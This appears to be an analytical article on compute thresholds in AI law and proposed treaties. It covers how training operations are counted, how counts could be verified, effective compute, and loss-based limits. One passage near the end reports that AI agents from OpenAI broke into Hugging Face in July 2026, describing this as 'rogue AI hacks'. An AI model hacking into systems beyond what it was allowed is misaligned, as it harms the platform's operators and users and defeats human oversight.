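Chip generation can still affect the total. Newer chips do more of their arithmetic in short number formats, so each operation may handle fewer bits. They also tend to have more memory, so they repeat less work. How much chip generation affects the total depends on how the law counts short-format and repeated operations.

### The thresholds in force

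Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations in total. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

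The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. The number isn't decisive here either, because the model must also be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify.

Other jurisdictions have settled on 10²⁶:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
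- New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used 10²⁶ "computational operations" and a training cost above $100 million. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the number to a decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is.

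The revoked Executive Order 14110 also used 10²⁶ for training runs, alongside its threshold for cluster speed.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that most training now uses floating-point numbers, but that this could change. A developer that trained in 8-bit integers might argue that the EU's wording doesn't cover its arithmetic. It couldn't argue this in California, where the law also counts integer operations.

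The EU's threshold did not change in 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission has been able to fine the developers of general-purpose models since 2 August, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, and that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ operations within months.

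### Training limits in proposed agreements

Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also limit the number of operations in a training run, and their thresholds for prohibition differ by a factor of 1,000. The table lists their levels beside the legal thresholds. The last two columns give the number of chips needed to reach each level in 100 days at 40% of peak 16-bit speed.

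| Training operations | Rule at this level | H100s | GB300s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | Scher: monitoring | 3 | 1 |
| 10²³ | EU: general-purpose model | 29 | 12 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher: prohibition | 290 | 120 |
| 10²⁵ | EU: systemic risk; Miotti and Aguirre: licence or monitoring; Al Ramiah: prohibition | 2,900 | 1,200 |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York, South Korea | 29,000 | 12,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and Aguirre: prohibition | 290,000 | 120,000 |

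A training run that the EU only requires developers to report would be illegal under Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal. A ban requires a more exact count, because overestimating the total by 20% does a developer little harm in a notification but could stop a legal run if the limit is a ban.

### The Commission's two methods

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate total training operations. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

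The hardware method calculates training compute as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the training time, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

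The architecture method uses the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of training operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In one example from the guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, P should include only the parameters used for each token.

Developers may use either method, or another one, but must document their assumptions. The 30% error margin on the reported figure is generous because developers have to make the first estimate before the main training run starts, when they have allocated chips but not used them. A developer whose estimate is below 10²⁵ operations has to keep tracking the total and notify the Commission if it will exceed that threshold.

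The notification must give the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵. With a 30% margin, the second figure carries little information. The margin matters more near the threshold, where a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is within the margin but above the threshold.

#### The one-third rule

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the operations used to train the original. It uses a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more operations on a larger model. If the threshold were a fixed number, a company could heavily modify a small model without reaching it, while minor changes to a very large model would exceed it.

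If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present.

### A worked estimate: Thomson

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) includes a calculation that follows the Commission's hardware method step by step. Thomson Reuters built the Thomson family of models for legal, tax and news work by further training Alibaba's open Qwen models. It used only B200 chips and took each chip's peak speed as 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the 16-bit speed without sparsity.

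The table groups the stages of training for the larger model. Continued pre-training is further training on text, done the way the original developer did it. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. The reinforcement learning figures include 32 GPUs that ran another model to score Thomson's answers.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Utilisation | Operations |
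| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued pre-training | 36,300 | 85% | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Preference training | 1,000 | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 15,400 | 35% | 4.3 × 10²² |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 35,100 | 56% | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Total | 87,800 | 65% | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At peak speed, the same chips would have done 7.1 × 10²³ operations in that time. At 30% utilisation, a standard assumption, they would have done 2.1 × 10²³. The stage-by-stage result is 2.2 times as high as that. All three totals are far below 10²⁵, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't fall under the rules for systemic risk.

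Utilisation is the least certain input. Chen and colleagues measured it while training a smaller model and applied the results to the larger one. The reinforcement learning measurements varied by 16.5 percentage points around the 35% figure and 19.3 around the 56% figure. If utilisation in every stage were at the top of its range, the total would rise by about 17%, which is still within the Commission's margin.

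The 85% figure for continued pre-training is harder to accept, because large runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak speed. Common monitoring tools report the share of time a chip is doing anything, which can be close to 100% while the chip runs at half its peak speed. If the 85% was measured this way, the total operation count is too high.

The architecture method would test the 85% figure. The base model has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, so 2.5 × 10²³ operations correspond to about 2.5 trillion tokens. If the training set was much smaller than that, 85% can't be right. Chen and colleagues describe this cross-check but don't give a number for it.

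#### Does the base model count?

Thomson's total covers only the work that Thomson Reuters did. But the Commission also counts the training behind any existing weights (a model's learned parameters) that a developer builds into its own model, so Alibaba's training of Qwen would count too. If Qwen trained on 36 trillion tokens, as two of the small models in the Commission's examples did, the architecture method gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding Thomson's own stages brings the total to 4.1 × 10²⁴, so the conclusion would still hold, but by a much smaller margin.

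On the same assumption, a third of Qwen's total is 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Thomson Reuters's 4.6 × 10²³ is below that, so it would not count as the provider of a new model. It would count if Qwen had been trained on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens.

If the company had no way to estimate Qwen's total, it would have to use the Commission's substitutes. If Qwen posed systemic risk, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and Thomson would have used about a seventh of that and taken on no new duties. If Qwen did not pose systemic risk, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²², and Thomson would be 14 times over it and become a provider. The rule makes sense as a stand-in for a fraction of an unknown total, because models without systemic risk are usually smaller, but it works badly for models between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations.

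### How the number format moves the count

The Commission asks for a chip's peak speed without naming a number format. In its own examples it uses the 16-bit speed without sparsity. A developer that read a different line of the B200's datasheet would get a very different total for the same 87,800 GPU-hours:

| B200 peak speed used | At full peak | At 65% | At 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit, 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 7.1 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²³ |
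| 8-bit, 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| 4-bit, 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 8.5 × 10²³ |

Leaving aside the full-peak column, the highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of nearly nine. This spread would not matter if developers always measured utilisation against the peak they use in the calculation, because peak speed times utilisation equals delivered speed. For example, a chip that runs at 65% of its 16-bit peak is running at about 32% of its 8-bit peak, and both give the same total. Errors arise when someone combines a typical utilisation from one source with a peak from another.

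An auditor can also underestimate the count. If a developer trains a model on GB300s at 40% of their 4-bit peak and the auditor assumes 40% of their 16-bit peak, the auditor will find a sixth of the true number of operations and estimate a run of 10²⁵ operations at 1.7 × 10²⁴. The architecture method avoids this error because it doesn't use chip speed.

#### Should a 4-bit operation count as much as a 16-bit one?

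The Commission counts all operations equally, while total processing performance (TPP) gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one, so clusters with the same TPP can perform operations at different rates. At the 12 million TPP limit on rented chips, a company could have 757 H100s or 200 GB300s. At 40% of peak, the H100s would need 386 days to do 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits, while the GB300s would need 96 days at 4 bits.

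Counting operations equally at every precision suits a threshold that stands in for a model's capabilities. If two developers train the same model on the same data, one at 16 bits and the other at 8, and the results are about equally good, there is no reason for only one of them to report. Equal counting also keeps the architecture method simple. The drawback is that training at very low precision can produce a slightly worse model or need extra steps to reach the same quality, so the developer uses more of its allowance for the same result. Weighting operations by bits would overcorrect, because a developer who moved from 16 bits to 4 could train a model four times as large, or on four times as much data, without reporting it.

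### What counts towards the total

The hardest questions are about which operations to count toward a model's total. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count every operation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission says its list of exceptions may change as the technology does.

| Work | Included in the 10²⁵ test |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
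| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training behind existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
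| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | No |

For the lower threshold of 10²³ operations, the Commission counts only operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters, so generating synthetic data doesn't count toward it.

#### Repeated and wasted work

During the forward pass, chips store intermediate results for the backward pass. If memory is short, they can discard these and recompute them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, an increase of a third. If this repeated work counted, the same model would have a higher total on chips with less memory. The Commission excludes it, which keeps the total neutral between chip generations.

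The hardware method doesn't distinguish repeated calculations from original ones, because a chip is equally busy during both. A developer that repeated every forward pass and used this method would report 8 operations for every 6 that count. The excess is 25% of the reported figure, just within the margin.

Failed runs cause a similar mismatch. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ operations on a model, dislikes the result, deletes it and trains a new one from scratch with another 6 × 10²⁴. The Commission doesn't explicitly mention failed training runs, but it excludes work that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. On that reasoning, the new model's total is 6 × 10²⁴. If the developer had instead spent the second 6 × 10²⁴ on further training of the first model, the chips would have done the same amount of work, but the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the developer would have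 to notify the Commission.

#### Synthetic data and distillation

Generating text takes only forward passes, or about 2 operations per parameter per token, but the models that do it can be large. Suppose a developer uses a model with 200 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and trains a model with 50 billion parameters on it. Generation takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training takes 3 × 10²³. Because discarded samples count, generation makes up 93% of the total. If the developer published all 10 trillion tokens, it would not have to count the operations used to generate them, since the Commission reasons that people can't always tell such text from other public data.

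In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The Commission counts the operations used to generate the teacher's text for the student, but not those used to train the teacher. A company could therefore distil a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations into a student that took 8 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not apply to the student. If the company had started the student from the teacher's weights instead, it would have had to count all 5 × 10²⁵ operations as well. New York's 2025 bill addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing had cost more than $5 million.

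#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a token used in one update takes 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. Generating attempts that never reach the training step adds more. The formula of 6 operations per parameter per token therefore understates the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the hardware method also works poorly because utilisation varies widely.

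The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, which scores attempts, but doesn't mention the compute used to run one. Thomson's developers included the GPUs that did their scoring, which made up about 6% of the total. Including them seems right under the general rule, since the scores shape the model.

#### Several runs, several kinds of chip

A developer can't restart the count by pausing, because the Commission treats everything the same company does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of one life cycle. The count also includes all the chips used, wherever they are, so operations at ten unconnected sites that each fall under a hardware cap still add up to a single total for the model.

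Suppose a developer trains a model on 2,000 H100s for 60 days, then on 1,000 GB300s for another 60, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The H100s contribute 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations and the GB300s 5.2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 9.3 × 10²⁴. This is below the 10²⁵ reporting threshold, so the developer releases the model without notifying anyone. Six months later, it adds 8 × 10²³ operations of reinforcement learning, which takes the total past the threshold, and it must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

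### Epoch AI's criticisms and the replies

In a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argued that counts of training operations were becoming a worse guide to what models can do. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of the operations. Developers have since relied more on other methods. The essay raises three objections to using the counts as a guide.

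One objection to thresholds counted in training operations is that some operations improve a model more than others. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% at the end, although this stage took only about a fifth as many operations as pre-training. A plain sum counts both kinds of operation equally. Another objection is that regulators miss some operations, including those used for teacher models, reward models and much of the data preparation. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training budget, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. The last objection is that tools and the computing a model uses when it runs also raise its abilities.

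The EU's rules partly address the complaint about missing operations because, as the essay acknowledges, they count the operations used to generate private synthetic data. Epoch AI's own estimates include pre-training and post-training but leave out synthetic data, so a model could have a lower total in Epoch AI's database than in a correct EU filing.

Heim and Koessler had already argued that the exact method of counting was not critical, because the operations used in pre-training were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth, and an error of a factor of two equals six months. They also argued that fine-tuning was small beside pre-training, apart from exceptions such as Swift, a small robotics model. That argument has held up poorly, because Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning, was growing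 about tenfold every three to five months, which is too fast for it to stay small.

A regulator could give reinforcement learning operations extra weight, but this would bring back the difficulty of converting between chips. The right weight would depend on the strength of the base model and the quality of the scoring, and it would change with each new method. Epoch AI doesn't propose a weight. It recommends research into better measures, more direct testing of models, and perhaps rules for applications or whole companies. It also defends the plain count as a first filter, because developers allocate compute before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably still come from those who spend the most.

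Compute spent running a model is the one gap in these thresholds that better counting of training operations can't close. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU threshold, the revoked US threshold and Britain's voluntary code all leave it out. The paper cites four ways to build a powerful model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute on each answer. The European Commission's rules on existing weights cover much of the first three when a single developer does all the work, but they don't cover the last, which requires no extra training.

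### Checking a count from outside

All of these systems depend on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have not set up an independent technical way to confirm reported totals or find unreported runs.

Cloud companies already hold the most useful evidence. For billing, they record which chips a customer used and for how long, and often the network layout and power draw. Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed gives an upper limit on the customer's operations without estimating utilisation. For Thomson, the limit is 2.8 × 10²⁴ even if every operation had used 4 bits, so the billing records alone would show that its own training stayed below 10²⁵. Nobody can do 10²⁵ operations with fewer than about 309,000 B200-hours, so cloud companies could ignore customers below that figure and look more closely at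 the rest. Ansari describes a similar proposal in which cloud companies would set warnings at fractions of the threshold.

The records don't cover companies that own their chips, including some of the biggest developers, and they don't combine a customer's use of several clouds. Customers who want to hide a run can split it between providers, and low-communication training has made this easier.

Billing records also don't show what the chips did. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals, and it was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Power use alone can indicate that a large cluster is busy, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would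 raise a false alarm.

A more direct check would be a log of operations kept by the chip itself. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. They are meant for debugging software, and people with access to the chip's firmware can reach them, so they are weak evidence unless the developer is cooperative. One proposal would spread small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

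Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, prefer a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure. It would watch the data entering and leaving the accelerator and could confirm, without revealing the model, that a developer had followed a rule. They work through how such processors could count operations in a run that uses many accelerators. For checking past work, they think a seal that makes tampering visible is enough, because an inspector would notice interference with a large number of chips.

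Nobody has yet shown that these devices work outside the laboratory. Ansari rates them as needing research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus about four more years before enough chips have them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designs built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, and hope that modified network cards could be ready sooner.

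Even a perfect counter would record every operation a chip performed, including those for repeated calculations, deleted models, safety tests and answers to customers, which current law leaves out of a developer's total. To work out the legal total from the chip's count, an inspector has to know which work produced which model. One method Koopmanschap and Barten list is to rerun part of a declared workload. The developer would save copies of the model during training, and the inspector would pick a stretch between two copies, repeat it and compare the result. This could confirm that a declared run took place, but a run the developer kept secret would have no saved copies to check.

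If makers built counters into new accelerators, regulators could check work on those chips but would still rely on the developer's own reports for work on older ones. A developer with both would have a reason to do any undeclared training on the older chips.

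## How far a fixed threshold tracks capability

Even if regulators could count training operations perfectly, models trained at a threshold fixed in law would gradually become more capable, because developers keep finding ways to get a better model out of the same number of operations. The faster training methods improve, the faster this happens.

### Effective compute

Developers can train a stronger model by using faster chips, by using more chips (or running them for longer), or by using better algorithms, such as a more efficient model design. Faster chips and extra chips both raise the number of operations. Better algorithms raise what each operation achieves. Effective compute combines all three. It is the number of operations that older methods would have needed for the same result:

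**effective compute = operations × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year**

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose a company doubles its chips every year, replaces them with chips that are 1.6 times as fast, and improves its algorithms at that rate. If it keeps its training runs equally long, two years bring these changes:

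| Measure | What it includes | Growth in two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | More chips | 4 times |
| Operations | More chips and faster chips | 10 times |
| Effective compute | More chips, faster chips and better algorithms | 370 times |

If the company's first model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations, its model two years later takes about 5 × 10²⁵, which is still below California's threshold of 10²⁶. With the original algorithms, that second model would take about 1.8 × 10²⁷.

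The next table applies the same arithmetic to a fixed limit. For a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today, it gives the operations needed in later years and the number of H100s that could do them in 100 days at 40% of peak 16-bit speed. The last two columns assume that the operations needed fall by a factor of three each year, which is close to an estimate that Ho and others published in 2024.

| Years later | Operations, sixfold gain | H100s | Operations, threefold gain | H100s |
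| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,900 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 810 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 140 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |

At the sixfold rate, the result drops below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months, and at the threefold rate after about 25 months. Faster chips further reduce the number needed, so 320 GB300s could replace the 810 H100s in the third row.

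The sixfold figure depends on how Ho and colleagues measure capability. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using this formula:

**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the formula puts old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Researchers can then compare how many operations models from different years needed to reach the same capability.

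Summarizing a model's capability in one number is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so efficiency may be improving faster for some skills than for others. Most of the operation counts in these comparisons are also outside estimates. If the estimates are too high for recent models, the true efficiency gain is larger than it appears.

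### The argument over a first filter

Heim and Koessler, whose 2024 paper on training compute thresholds came up in the previous section, make the best-known case for counting operations anyway:

1. Models that use more training operations tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.
2. Developers can estimate the count before training and outsiders can check it afterwards, as Epoch AI also argues, whereas a capability test has to wait for a model.
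3. A filter only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests and other evidence can then decide what the developer must do.
4. So regulators should use operations as a first filter, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, also supports compute as an initial filter.

Hooker (2024) disputes the link between operations and capability in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. In one of the paper's examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training the Llama model took about 7 × 10²³, roughly a fifth as many.

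Among models that similar companies train at about the same time, more operations still usually seem to produce a better model. A defender of a fixed threshold can therefore object to comparing models from different years, but this tendency supports a threshold that changes over time.

The tendency can fail even within one company and one year, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap about equal to what the whole frontier gains in a year. A threshold on pretraining alone could have caught GPT-4.5 and missed the stronger GPT-5. Legal thresholds also count reinforcement learning, which would narrow the difference in operations between the two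 models.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can choose the right threshold. When the Biden administration picked 10²⁶ operations in 2023, no known model had used that many, so officials couldn't have known what such a model could do. Heim and Koessler's argument still holds if the threshold is low enough, because extra paperwork for some developers is mostly a smaller problem than missing a dangerous model.

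Hooker also objects that danger isn't the same as general capability. A small model that designs proteins might be more worrying than a much larger chatbot. The 2023 executive order dealt with this by setting a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but governments can set such thresholds only for dangers they have already thought of.

The dispute is mostly about whether the models that need attention exceed the threshold. If they do, the threshold can work as a filter even if it is crude in every other way.

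### How many models would cross the line

A threshold also has to produce a number of cases that a regulator can handle. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that number in three steps:

1. They project the total computing power that goes to AI, which grows about 4.1 times a year in their median case.
2. They assume that developers spend 40% of it on training models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
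3. They divide that training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster every year. Kumar and Manning warn that governments could have too few staff for the work, or could burden far more companies than they intended.

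They also tried a threshold tied to the largest training run so far, which covers every model within a factor of ten of it. This gives a steady 14 to 16 new models a year in the median forecast. In their figures for 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra was the largest model, at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the models within a factor of ten of it used about 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total. That is enough for 2.4 models as large as Gemini Ultra or 24 models a tenth as large, so the count was somewhere in between. The count stays the same if every run becomes four times as large, because the total and the size of each model both grow fourfold.

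The forecast could be too low because its data cover only notable models, so they undercount models, especially smaller ones. It could be too high because the EU doesn't regulate models that developers release only elsewhere, and because companies may not keep scaling as they did up to 2023. Each earlier GPT release used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last, a pattern that would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ operations. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work.

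### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He added that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

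Kumar and Manning's starting data are largely outside estimates like these, so there may have been fewer models above the thresholds than they thought, though one company's figures can't refute a forecast for the whole industry. More importantly, the disclosure weakens the assumption that the most capable models will be above 10²⁶, so a regulator could get the number of models roughly right and still miss some of the most capable ones.

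Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could on its own miss some strong models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and McCandlish blamed reliance on the threshold for leaving that incident outside regulation. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that California's SB 53 didn't apply to the hack.

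Anthropic supported a threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point when California was writing SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors. But a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress at the sixfold annual rate.

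Analysts worried most about international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A, one such proposal, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter added that covert projects would be easier, so a pause couldn't last as long.

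Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, was less alarmed. He pointed out that a claim about "most" Claude models allows for the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then give about three times as much effective compute, so a covert developer using those methods would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match it. This is a fair reply for 2026, but at the sixfold annual rate the requirement would fall below 3 × 10²⁴ operations in two years, which about 800 H100s could perform in 100 days.

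Nesov's estimates also show that a count of operations can leave out important information, such as the number format. He had guessed that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.x, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, but he now thinks Anthropic probably used 16 bits. He notes that Nvidia's Rubin chip is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the format matters more on Rubin than on older chips.

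### Limits on pretraining loss

Because effective compute is hard to measure, a regulator might prefer to measure the result of training directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to do this in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026).

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers calculate its loss on text it has never seen by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is why OpenAI also calls the loss log-perplexity. The table converts OpenAI's figures into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

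| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities at that level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to pass each limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he has not set a first limit or a date.

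Loss avoids several problems with counting operations because it doesn't depend on the chips, their number format or how busy they were, and any improvement in pretraining algorithms lowers it. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR, writing in a personal capacity, who considers loss much better than compute for this reason.

Losses are also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI measured these losses on its internal codebase, which other companies don't have, and companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, if developer A splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.9 per token, its total loss is 225. If developer B splits the file into 200 tokens and has a loss of 1.1 per token, its total is 220. B's model predicts the file slightly better, although its loss per token is higher. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's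 AI chief, suggested reporting the total loss per byte instead. Microsoft could already compare one of its models, MAI-2 Base, directly, because the model uses OpenAI's tokens and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819.

Equal drops in loss also don't correspond to equal gains in ability. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows where the floor is. If the floor were 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.7 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. Pachocki accepts that small gains near the floor would correspond to larger leaps in ability, so a limit would need finer steps as models improved.

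#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but argues that they make a poor limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the evidence, which comes from four OpenAI models. The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled and updated form of Ho and colleagues' scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
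| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason through problems but barely changed their loss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't rule out greater ability.

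Ho and colleagues' published scores put GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's version of the index. OpenAI's own loss curve also supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a regulator who watched only the loss would have seen almost no progress at OpenAI. Yet the frontier was speeding up during much of that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best capability score grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two.

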